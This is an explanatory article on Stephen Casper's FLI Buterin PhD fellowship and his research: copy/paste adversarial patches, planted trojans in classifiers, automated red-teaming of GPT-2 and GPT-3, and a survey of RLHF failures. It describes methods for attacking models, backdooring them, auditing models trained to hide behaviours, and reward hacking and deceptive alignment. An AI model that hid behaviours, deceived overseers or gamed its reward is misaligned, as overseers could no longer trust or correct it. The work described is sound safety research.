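# Stephen Casper's Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship at MIT

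## The first Buterin Fellowships and their terms, 2021–2022

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety pays doctoral students to study how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, and how to make one less likely. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, created the award in 2021 with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI named its first eight PhD fellows in the summer of 2022. Stephen Casper, a computer science student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of them and planned to work on "interpretable and robust AI".

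### Buterin's donation

Buterin gave the money in 2021 and attached no conditions to it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page. FLI describes him there as its largest donor by far, states that he has no role in its decisions, and explains that part of the gift serves as an endowment. The page doesn't give the amount, but it was at most $670.5 million, the total FLI received from all donors in 2021 according to the tax filings in *Future Of Life Institute*, an entry in ProPublica's database of American nonprofits. The total the year before was less than half a million dollars. *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry in InfluenceWatch's online directory of advocacy groups, values the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, which would leave under $5 million from all other donors in 2021.

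Neither figure equals the cash FLI ended up with. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. It had only $2.4 million in assets at the start of the year, so nearly all of the loss must have come from selling assets donated that year.

The fellowships were funded from a much smaller sum, a grants programme of $25 million over several years that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in 2021. FLI thanked Buterin and the online community around another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, for the programme. "Shiba Inu Grants" were to fund projects and "Buterin Fellowships" were to fund people. FLI's early plans for the fellowships were loose, ranging from summer programmes for high-school students to postdoctoral posts. That autumn, it opened a PhD fellowship and a postdoctoral fellowship.

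### What the fellows got

*FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) set out the terms when FLI announced the winners. FLI would fund each PhD fellow for five years, with an extension possible. At universities in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, the annual funding covered tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000, and came with a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing. Elsewhere, FLI adjusted the stipend to local conditions. Fellows could also expect invitations to workshops with other researchers in the field.

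The stipend and research fund together come to at most $50,000 a year, or $250,000 over five years, excluding tuition and fees. These figures are calculated from the fellowship's terms, as FLI has not published what it paid Casper. They assume a new $10,000 for research every year, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) describes. The total would be higher if the fellowship were extended and lower if the stipend were below the cap.

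FLI may also have paid less than the ceiling for some fellows. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had its own fellowship and split the funding equally with FLI for people who held both awards. Jones mentions no such arrangement for Casper.

Almost 100 applications came in for the PhD and postdoctoral awards together. A panel of 25 academics from outside FLI chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon of UC Berkeley, so roughly one application in eleven succeeded. That is a fairly small field for a call that, as Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, pointed out, had no geographic limits. Four of the eight PhD fellows were at Berkeley, and Casper was the only one at MIT. The postdoctoral award paid $80,000 a year plus research expenses for three years, but FLI renewed it annually on the strength of a progress report. Jones lists no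 such check for the PhD students, who could therefore plan further ahead. (FLI has since added a pledge about later employment to the terms, and in 2026 it paused the programme.)

FLI changed the eligibility rules within weeks of the launch. On 23 September 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, shared FLI's call and explained that it was aimed at people starting a PhD in 2022, "not at existing PhD students". In early October FLI opened the award to existing students who would otherwise lack funding for AI existential safety research.

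Casper needed that change because he was already an MIT student by the application deadline of 29 October, and the first version of the rules would have excluded him. According to the biography in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a note on his undergraduate thesis, he had been pursuing his PhD since September 2021. Under the second version, he qualified only as someone who lacked other funding for this kind of research. His eligibility doesn't imply that he would have had to leave MIT without the fellowship, since a student can have a stipend from a department, or from an adviser's grant for another project, and still have no funding for the subject FLI cared about.

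### Casper before the award

By 2022 Casper had been committed to the subject for about four years. He grew up in Idaho Falls and studied statistics at Harvard, where he spent part of the summer of 2018 on a bioinformatics project. That year he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira in 2026 that the book helped persuade him he could do more good in AI than in biotechnology, and that he quickly dropped his other plans.

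In his final year at Harvard, Casper hoped to go to graduate school, according to *Stephen M. Casper*, a profile in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson* (Abugov and Shang, 2020). If he didn't get in, he planned to work as a machine learning engineer for a few years. In the long run, he wanted to publish research at a university or nonprofit and help prevent what he called the "artificial intelligence apocalypse". He sat on the board of Harvard's club for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. He had also founded an introductory course that more than 25 university groups adopted.

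Outside his own department, Casper gained research experience at Harvard's Kreiman Lab, which studies vision in brains and machines, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Stephen Casper*. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023), recalled that Casper had interned with him at Berkeley.

Casper's adviser at MIT was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. On his faculty page, Hadfield-Menell describes alignment as the attempt to make AI systems act on the goals and values of their users and of society at large. The group's work includes research on the insides of AI systems and on learning from human feedback, which suited Casper's interests.

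Casper's Harvard thesis reflects those interests. It was about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, such as the score in a video game. Casper trained one player to make another fail, and let the attacker see the victim's internal state while they played. He described this as giving one AI system "mind reading" powers over another. The attacks worked better with that access, and training against such an attacker made the victim harder to beat. Casper also tried an attacker that had no direct access and relied on a model of the victim learned from the outside, but the results were poor and he left it out of the final paper.

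### Networks, and ways to find their faults

The players in that thesis were neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand. In the simplest kind of training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots are language models trained further in how to respond to people.

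Engineers who build a network this way know how they trained it but not what rules it learned. It may give the right answer on every example they try and still rely on a pattern that fails on others. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network gets from its input to its output, for instance by identifying which internal activity corresponds to which concept. Someone who understood that well enough could predict a failure before it happened.

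Red-teaming is a more direct approach. People or other programs search for inputs that make a model fail, such as a doctored photograph that it mislabels or a request that gets a chatbot to give help its developers meant it to refuse. The developers can then fix these failures.

One way to fix it is adversarial training, which repeats two steps. The first searches for the change to an input, within a set limit, that most increases the network's error. The second adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered input. This makes the network more robust, or harder to fool, at least with the kinds of changes the search can find. Changes it missed can still fool the network, which is a large part of the case for better search methods. The thesis had suggested that looking inside the victim network was one such method.

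### Did the topic fit FLI's definition?

FLI's definition of AI existential safety research covers two kinds of work. The first is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which kinds of research could reduce that risk. FLI defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, such as extinction. The second kind is technical research that could, if successful, help reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to extremely low levels. FLI's 2021 call included the same two kinds in nearly the same words.

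The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, as of 2026, then gives examples and exclusions. The first round's reviewers may have used a different list, but this one is the best guide to what FLI has in mind.

Under analysis, FLI would accept a set of technical problems with an argument that solving them would reduce the risk, or an argument that an existing set is misguided. It would also accept a precise account of the properties that make an AI system more or less likely to cause a catastrophe, with ways to measure them. Its technical examples include:

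- interpretability and verification, so far as they help people judge whether a system's future behaviour, perhaps in unfamiliar situations, could be catastrophic
- work on giving AI systems objectives that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources
- formal theories of advanced AI, where these help to predict or prevent a catastrophe
- protection of advanced AI against cyberattacks

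Solving problems that the first branch has identified, or building benchmarks for them, also counts. Preventing lesser harms, such as collisions between self-driving cars or racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, does not automatically count. FLI considers this work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Research that simply makes AI more capable does not automatically count either. Both kinds of work can still qualify if they are part of a coherent plan to generalise the results and use them against existential risk.

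The list therefore explicitly includes the "interpretable" half of Casper's topic, though with a condition attached. It does not mention the "robust" half, which could qualify as protection against attack or as a problem that earlier analysis had marked as important, but can just as easily fall under the exclusions. Casper's own thesis is a borderline case, since Abugov and Shang described its subject as a type of threat that could be relevant for self-driving cars, and FLI uses self-driving cars to illustrate what it does not automatically fund.

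On balance, Casper's topic fits the Future of Life Institute's category because of the research's purpose. In his FLI profile, he describes looking for mostly automated ways to find and fix flaws in how networks handle concepts that people can understand. Such a method might carry over from today's models to more dangerous ones, and Casper had been open since his student days about wanting to prevent the worst outcomes. Without that purpose, a paper on fooling an image classifier could fall outside the category even if its method were almost the same.

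### Acknowledged support and listed results

FLI funded a person rather than a particular project, so identifying the papers its money helped to produce takes some care. Two kinds of record help. *Acknowledged support* is FLI funding credited in the paper itself, usually in a short note near the references. A *listed result* is a paper that FLI names on its fellowship page as a result of the programme, whether or not the paper contains such a credit.

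Casper and his co-authors first posted *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* in October 2021. In the acknowledgements, they credited part of their funding to Harvard's Undergraduate Office of Research and Fellowships. Casper was at MIT by then, so a paper's date and its author's current university can be poor clues to who funded it.

The Future of Life Institute lists two results under Casper's name alone, both from 2023. One is about red-teaming language models and the other is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safety training. The institute lists a third, the survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, under Casper and two other fellows from his year, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar.

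An acknowledgement is better evidence than FLI's list that FLI's money went into a paper, because it comes from the people who spent the money. But it seldom states how much of the work the money covered, and on a paper with many authors it may refer to one person's stipend. Inclusion in FLI's list shows a looser connection. The list includes the jailbreak paper, whose first author, Rusheb Shah, was not a Buterin fellow, and several papers from the lab of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who has since become a professor in Toronto. Neither an acknowledgement nor the list can show whether a paper would have existed without the grant.

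A paper's absence from the list is even weaker evidence of whether the fellowship supported it. Casper's entries stop in 2023, but SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a biography on the website of a Singapore government conference, still credits the fellowship with supporting his work in April 2025.

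## Interpretability and red-teaming as ways to find flaws, 2022–2023

Developers usually check a network on a test set, which is made up of examples held back from training. A test set often has the same gaps as the training data. If forks appear only beside food in both, a network that treats a fork as a sign of food will score well, and the test won't show how it handles forks elsewhere. In the first year of his fellowship, Casper worked on three papers about finding failures that a test set misses, two on image classifiers and one on language models.

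Casper told AXRP in 2023 that he valued interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix bugs. He did not object to basic science, but thought it was easier to tell whether the field was progressing if its tools had a practical use. The failure that worried him most was "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well throughout training and testing but badly when some rare trigger appears. This concern brings the work within FLI's definition of AI existential safety research.

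### SNAFUE

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, November 2022) introduced Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE). A copy/paste attack pastes a small photograph of one thing onto a photograph of another so that a classifier gives a particular wrong answer. For example, pasting in a cat made a classifier label a photocopier as a "printer" and an envelope as a "carton".

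Researchers could already make artificial patches that fool a classifier, as Casper had in his 2021 paper. But these are often hard to describe, and even a recognisable one may work through some hidden pattern that people can't see. SNAFUE uses the artificial patches only as a guide to real photographs that have the same effect:

1. The researchers choose a source class, such as photocopiers, and a target class, such as printers. They adjust the internal activations of an image generator until it produces patches that push any photocopier towards "printer". They make 30 and keep the best ten.
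2. They run these ten patches and 265,457 ordinary images through the classifier, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer. Each image becomes a list of numbers that reflects how the network represents it.
3. They discard ordinary images that the classifier already associates with the target class, since a photograph of a printer would prove nothing. From the rest, they take the 300 whose activations are most similar to those of any artificial patch.
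4. They paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target.

The comparison in step 3 gives more weight to the artificial patches that worked best and to activations that vary little across the ten patches. If an activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ across the patches, its weight is 1 − σ/μ, or zero when σ exceeds μ. The step saves a lot of computing because the researchers process the ordinary images only once and reuse the results for every attack.

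Earlier researchers had found nine copy/paste attacks on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help. Casper and colleagues then paired each class with the five that the network most easily confused it with, which made 5,000 attacks and 50,000 patches. Of these patches, 6.9% worked at least half the time, compared with only 10.4% of pieces taken from actual photographs of the target class.

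SNAFUE did much worse when the two classes had little in common. With road safety in mind, the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs and traffic lights. Only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time. Most of the serious weaknesses SNAFUE found were therefore confusions between things that already look alike, such as photocopiers and printers, which are less alarming than mistaking a pedestrian for a traffic light.

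The method could also fail in less obvious ways. It could not find a feature that was missing from its pool of images. Sometimes it found a near-copy of the target, as when pictures of African elephants made the classifier label a hippopotamus an "Indian elephant". In other cases, the ten images it selected had no clear common feature, so a person would learn little about the flaw from them.

### A benchmark with planted flaws

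SNAFUE could show that a flaw existed, but not how many others it had missed, because nobody has a complete list of a network's flaws. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by planting trojans, flaws that make a network give a chosen wrong output when a trigger feature appears. Since they knew all the triggers, they could check whether an interpretability tool helped people identify them. Ordinary test images would not reveal most of these trojans, so finding them is similar to looking for an unknown bug.

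The researchers planted 12 trojans in one ImageNet classifier by altering or relabelling a few training images and then training it a little further. For each patch or style trojan, they altered one image in 3,000. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type (four of each) | Trigger | Example | Success on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji turns anything into a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
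| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork turns anything into a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The natural-feature trojans are the most realistic. A network that learns to label any image containing a fork as a cicada makes the same kind of mistake as one that learns to associate forks with food from normal ImageNet photographs.

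Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. They gave each tool images containing a patch trigger and measured how well its markings matched the patch's position. They compared the tools with a simple edge detector, which outlines shapes and has no information about the network. Most of the tools struggled to beat it. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, did so consistently.

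This is a poor result for attribution tools, particularly as the test favored them by supplying images that trigger the bug. An engineer who already has such images can simply look at them. Casper suggested on AXRP that these tools might still have legal uses, such as showing whether an automated hiring decision depended on an applicant's race.

Synthesis tools create images designed to make a model produce a given output, in the hope that the trigger will be visible in them. They don't need an example of the trigger. The researchers tested nine tools, seven of them from earlier work. The other two were SNAFUE and a new version of Casper's 2021 method that could generate many patches quickly. For each trojan, they showed people a tool's ten best images and asked which of eight possible triggers the images resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people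 judged each tool, and a tenth group saw the output of all nine together.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best single tool helped people pick the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, about four times the rate expected by chance. None of the tools worked on the style trojans. The best tools were useful, but people using them still chose wrongly about half the time, and nobody debugging a real network has a list of options to choose from.

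The group that saw all the tools' output did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and his co-authors concluded that the field should build a varied set of tools rather than look for a single best one. They also found that images based on individual neurons inside the network helped less than images based on its output for the target class. This counts against trying to understand a whole network from a few of its parts.

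Three of the four strongest tools came from Casper and his collaborators, who had also designed the test. The 2024 competition was a useful check because outsiders could try to do better. One team set a new record with a modified version of Casper's generator method, and two teams identified all four extra trojans that the organisers had kept secret. Entrants still could not identify the style trojans.

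Casper and colleagues cautioned that the benchmark used only 12 trojans and one kind of survey. Multiple choice can also make a useless tool look good. One tool produced little more than noise, and people may have picked the right texture because the noise looked even less like the alternatives. The researchers' most important caveat was that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find. They also did not consider failing the benchmark strong evidence against a tool.

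The scores may also have been too low, because the people surveyed did not know how the tools worked. In one case, a tool meant to show a fork produced something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and people chose "bowl". Casper thought he would have recognised the stripes as the tines of a fork, and called the results "a probable floor". The results may be a floor for experts looking for trojans, but trojans may still be easier to find than real bugs.

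### Planted flaws in language models since then

Interpretability tools can now find some planted flaws in language models. In a 2025 exercise, three of four research teams found an objective hidden in a model, according to *AuditBench* (2026). For that paper, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time.

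The best tool raised this to 58.0%, but it tried many varied prompts and did not look inside the models. Interpretability tools raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models trained hardest not to confess, they lowered it slightly.

Later work supports Casper's caveat about planted flaws. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours in small language models using several training methods, keeping their strength about equal. How well the tools worked depended heavily on the training method, and more realistic training often made the behaviour harder to find.

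Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They gave an AI agent three interpretability tools that had succeeded on planted flaws and asked it to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, but the tools did not help. Planting a behaviour often leaves concepts in a model's activations that are easy to notice because they have nothing to do with the prompt. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt itself, so there is no such clue.

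*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another way to reveal planted behaviours, by training a model a little further on a small, fixed set of examples. The method works in controlled settings without knowledge of the trigger, but it still needs comparison with others.

### Explore, Establish, Exploit

Anyone can see the mistake when an image classifier calls a fork a cicada, but with a language model people first have to decide what counts as a failure. Earlier automated red-teaming usually relied on an existing classifier to recognise bad outputs. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a developer who already has such a classifier can simply use it to filter the model's outputs. They thought red-teaming would be more valuable when the team starts with only a rough idea of what might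 go wrong, and proposed a three-step method.

In the first step, "explore", the team collects many outputs from the model, groups them by their internal representations, and samples equally from each group to get a varied set. In the second, "establish", people choose the labels they need and apply them to the sample, and the team trains classifiers on the labeled data. In the third, "exploit", a second language model learns by trial and error to write prompts that produce bad outputs. It gets a reward when the classifiers classify an output as bad, and a further reward for varied prompts. Without the reward for variety, it tended to repeat itself, and in one experiment 61 of 100 prompts were identical.

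The researchers first tried this on GPT-2-xl, an OpenAI model that was small by 2023 standards. To save labour, they used an existing toxicity classifier instead of human judges. It rated under 1% of the model's ordinary sentences as toxic, compared with 31% of those elicited by the new prompts. This is reasonable evidence that the attack worked. The toxicity classifier guided the search only indirectly, through other classifiers trained on its labels.

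The second experiment aimed to make a version of GPT-3 produce false statements. The researchers asked it for facts and had people label each of 20,000 results twice, creating the CommonClaim dataset. The standard was common knowledge, so the popular misconception that camels store water in their humps counted as true. A third label, "neither", covered opinions and vague or obscure claims. Overall, 60% of the statements counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

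Classifiers trained on these labels marked 30% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false, compared with 74% of the statements elicited by the new prompts. The prompts had converged on the topic of American party politics, and the responses resembled political misinformation.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the search with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. These classifiers labeled 95% of the elicited outputs false, but the outputs showed no real tendency to be false. They were mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. CREAK has no "neither" label, so the classifiers could only label such text true or false. The prompt-writing model was rewarded when they labeled an output false, so it learned to elicit text that they mislabeled that way.

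In a third version, ChatGPT labelled the same 20,000 statements, choosing from all three labels. The resulting classifiers were just as easy to fool, this time partly with nonsense that looked like computer code, so the missing label can't be the whole explanation.

| Source of the labels | Ordinary outputs marked false | Elicited outputs marked false | What the elicited outputs were like |
|---|---|---|---|
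| People (CommonClaim) | 30% | 74% | Political text resembling misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic or violent text, with no tendency to be false |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or nonsense, with no tendency to be false |

The 74% is weak evidence that GPT-3 was producing more falsehoods. The same classifiers had guided the search, so the prompt-writing model was rewarded for finding text that they marked as false, even when it was true. The score also rose sharply in the other two versions, where the attack had failed. On statements held back from training, the CommonClaim classifiers recognised only 44% of those that people had labelled false.

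Casper and colleagues anticipated this last point, arguing that the classifiers' accuracy mattered less than whether they gave the search a useful reward. That is a fair reason to use them to guide the search, but not to count the falsehoods afterwards. The elicited text is better evidence, and it does look more like misinformation than the text from the other two versions, though several of the published examples are too garbled to be claims. Human ratings of a random sample would have settled the question, but the paper reports none.

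The researchers described their method as a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper and many co-authors published a survey of RLHF the following month.

### Who paid for the papers

All three papers acknowledge FLI's support for Casper, but none names the fellowship. That support probably came from the fellowship, since FLI had chosen him for it in 2022.

All of this work had funders besides FLI. Open Philanthropy supported Kaivalya Hariharan, a co-author of both the SNAFUE paper and the trojan benchmark. The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative supported four other authors of the benchmark and partly supported three authors of *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. Open Philanthropy also paid some of that paper's computing and data costs, probably including some of the human labelling for CommonClaim.

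Of the three, only *Explore, Establish, Exploit* is on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) list of results, which also includes the paper on jailbreaks. The list omits SNAFUE and the trojan benchmark, although both papers credit FLI, so it understates what the grant supported.

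## The survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In 2023 it was the main method companies used to turn language models that only predicted text into chatbots such as GPT-4 or Claude, and they relied on it to make those chatbots safe. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) reviewed over 250 papers to work out what can go wrong with it in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Chatbots trained this way still leaked private information, invented facts and were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Research and product teams knew about many of these failures, but few people had tried to publish an organised account of them.

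### How RLHF works

In the first step, people judge examples of the model's output. They often see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Casper and colleagues write this as:

yᵢ = f(H, xᵢ, εᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example (which may contain several outputs), H is the person judging it, εᵢ is random noise, and yᵢ is the resulting feedback.

Asking a person about every output would take far too long, so in the second step the developers train another network to predict the feedback. This reward model gives any output x a score, r̂(x). Training looks for the scores that minimise:

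L = Σᵢ ℓ(r̂(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λᵣ

The loss ℓ measures how badly the scores fit the feedback, and λᵣ limits how closely the reward model fits quirks in the data. When the feedback compares two replies, A and B, developers usually assume that a person prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. Under this formula, equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives A a chance of about 88%.

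In the third step, the developers train the original model, which they now call the policy, to score well. They look for weights that maximise the average, over the outputs the policy produces, of:

r̂(x) + λₚ

The term λₚ penalizes the new model for drifting from the original. A common choice is −β log(πnew(x) / πold(x)), where π(x) is the probability that a model produces x and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that gets a high score.

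Developers usually repeat the cycle with fresh feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer even when they couldn't write one or define what makes it good in a formula.

Casper and colleagues also point out that H in the formulas is a single person with consistent wishes, whereas real feedback comes from many people, whose answers depend on the circumstances and who may not see everything that matters. In one experiment, people rated flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move in front of the object, which looked the same in the images as reaching for it.

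### Tractable and fundamental problems

The survey covers 23 problems, sorted by the part of RLHF they affect. Casper and colleagues label 13 of them tractable and 10 fundamental.

| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Six: unrepresentative evaluators; evaluators' harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of the data; careless mistakes; missing information; biased choice of examples | Four: tasks too hard for people to judge; outputs that mislead people; cost against quality; detailed feedback against quick feedback |
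| Reward model | One: expensive evaluation | Four: one person's values are hard to express as a reward; one reward can't represent a diverse society; wrong lessons from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Policy | Four: unstable training; vulnerability to attack; biases from the original model; loss of variety in outputs | Two: wrong goals learned from correct rewards; power-seeking |
| Joint training of reward model and policy | Two: errors that build up as the data shifts; deciding how often to collect new feedback | None |

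A problem counts as fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Better RLHF might reduce the problem, but developers would still have to use something else or add other safeguards. (The September 2023 version twice has "could be fully addressed with RLHF" where the authors evidently meant "could not".)

Casper and his coauthors admit that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp, and they describe five of the 23 cases as marginal. They call careless mistakes tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce them, though nobody can eliminate them. They call a reward model's poor generalization fundamental because no finite sample can cover every situation, though better sampling would help. Either problem could have been classified the other way, so the split of 13 to 10 is only a rough guide to how much of RLHF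 developers can repair.

Calling vulnerability to attack "tractable" is also generous. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks, and Casper was still working on the problem years later with latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activations during training.

### Outputs that mislead people

Human feedback records what people approve of, which may differ from what is true or good for them. If evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns to score confidence highly and the policy learns to sound confident. Casper and colleagues consider this problem fundamental because people will always make some mistakes, and RLHF rewards the policy for outputs that exploit those mistakes.

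There is good evidence that people miss serious errors. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The evidence that RLHF itself made models more misleading was weaker in 2023. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, also occurs in language models trained without RLHF. Casper and colleagues thought RLHF could amplify sycophancy in some cases, but left open how much of it RLHF causes.

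### One reward for people who disagree

The reward model gives each output a single score, regardless of who is judging it. Yet in three large RLHF projects, evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Developers usually treat this disagreement as noise, so the reward model learns the majority's view and loses minority preferences.

Comparisons add to the problem because they record which option a person prefers but not by how much. Casper and colleagues give an example in which people always see option A as worth 1. They see option B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and treat it as worth 0. B averages 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times as much as A. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so under the probability formula above, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The result would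 be the same if people saw B as worth 1,000 rather than 10.

The example concerns an evaluator who sometimes misses something, but the same arithmetic applies to a society in which 40% of people care intensely about B and 60% mildly prefer A. Numerical ratings would capture this difference in intensity, but people find them harder to give than comparisons and use the scale inconsistently.

Developers could build a reward model that represents several groups of evaluators, but they would still have to decide whose wishes to follow when the groups conflict. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation of AI alignment in general, and point out that democracies also fail to satisfy everyone but tend to be more acceptable than the alternatives. Calling the problem a fundamental limitation of RLHF is a little misleading, since replacing RLHF would not remove it.

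People's answers may also be poor evidence of what they want. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions without holding an opinion, make up preferences on the spot, and understand the same question differently. They argue that researchers should establish whether the answers measure real preferences before asking how to combine them.

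### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when the policy gets a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. The prompt-writing model in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* did this when it elicited toxic text that the classifiers mislabelled as false.

Any reward model scores some outputs too high and others too low. Training pushes the policy towards the highest scores, which an output can get by being very good or by being badly overrated, so these errors are less likely to cancel out than they would be for outputs picked at random. The harder the developers optimise, the more overrated outputs they are likely to get. The penalty λₚ helps by keeping the policy close to outputs the reward model has seen, although it also limits how much the policy can improve.

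Several results support this argument. Zhuang and Casper's adviser, Hadfield-Menell, proved in 2020 that under mild conditions one should expect reward hacking by default. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that unhackable rewards are very rare in complex environments. The same year, Pan and colleagues found in experiments that hacking became more likely as agents became more capable. Together, these results are strong reasons to expect some reward hacking, though they don't predict how much harm it would do in a particular chatbot.

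### Repairs, layers and disclosure

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to improve each part of RLHF:

- AI tools can help people give feedback, or give it themselves. In three experiments, however, people disagreed with the AI's feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. The 46% came from *Explore, Establish, Exploit*.
- People can rate parts of an answer, or each step of a solution, instead of giving one verdict on the whole.
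- Developers can train several reward models and make the policy cautious where their scores differ.
- Developers can use human feedback earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text, or replace reinforcement learning with training on well-chosen examples.

AI feedback can't solve the whole problem because someone must first make sure that the AI giving the feedback is itself aligned.

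None of these repairs removes the fundamental problems, so Casper and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards that fail in different ways. They would add adversarial training, outside audits and interpretability tools, which Casper had been working on for the previous year. This is sensible advice, but the safeguards may still fail together because, as they point out, many of RLHF's weaknesses are common to other methods.

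The survey also recommends that companies disclose how they use RLHF in high-stakes systems. These disclosures would include how a company chose and trained its evaluators, what kind of feedback they gave, how the reward model handled disagreement, and whether anyone had red-teamed the reward model and the policy. Companies would also report the failures they expected and how they planned to monitor and correct them. If publishing the details might help others build dangerous systems, a company could give them privately to auditors.

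The authors announced the survey on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. A reader objected that the case for transparency applied equally to other safety methods. According to the reply, the main benefits were not unique to RLHF, but some items on the list were.

A similar objection applies to most of the survey. Networks trained without human feedback can also learn the wrong goal or fail under attack, and Casper and colleagues present only the two joint-training problems as unique to RLHF. They argue that RLHF still needs special caution because it optimises for human approval, so its failures will tend to be ones that people struggle to notice. This argument is good for misleading outputs but less convincing for power-seeking or unstable training, which have little to do with approval. But a company that relies on RLHF has to deal with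 all 23 problems, whether or not RLHF causes them.

### Reception

One LessWrong reader called the survey probably the best resource on RLHF's problems, and another complained that it was missing citations. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in December 2023. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites it for RLHF's "well-documented limitations", which suggests it had quickly become a standard reference. In 2025 Casper and colleagues presented it as a poster at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

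Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues were more hopeful about RLHF in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covered the field more generally. In an early version, they described RLHF's effectiveness for alignment as debated but the approach as promising.

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularised the modern form of RLHF, had called it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. The complaint in the LessWrong announcement was that RLHF had instead done more for AI's capabilities than for its safety. Casper (2023), in a summary of the survey for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, took no position on whether this was good or bad. But he wrote that the longer he studied RLHF, the less certain he was that its use in deployed chatbots was a sign of a healthy safety field. Many of the chatbots' failures had got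 past the companies' own tests, and he worried that the same could happen with more advanced systems.

### When a computer gives the reward

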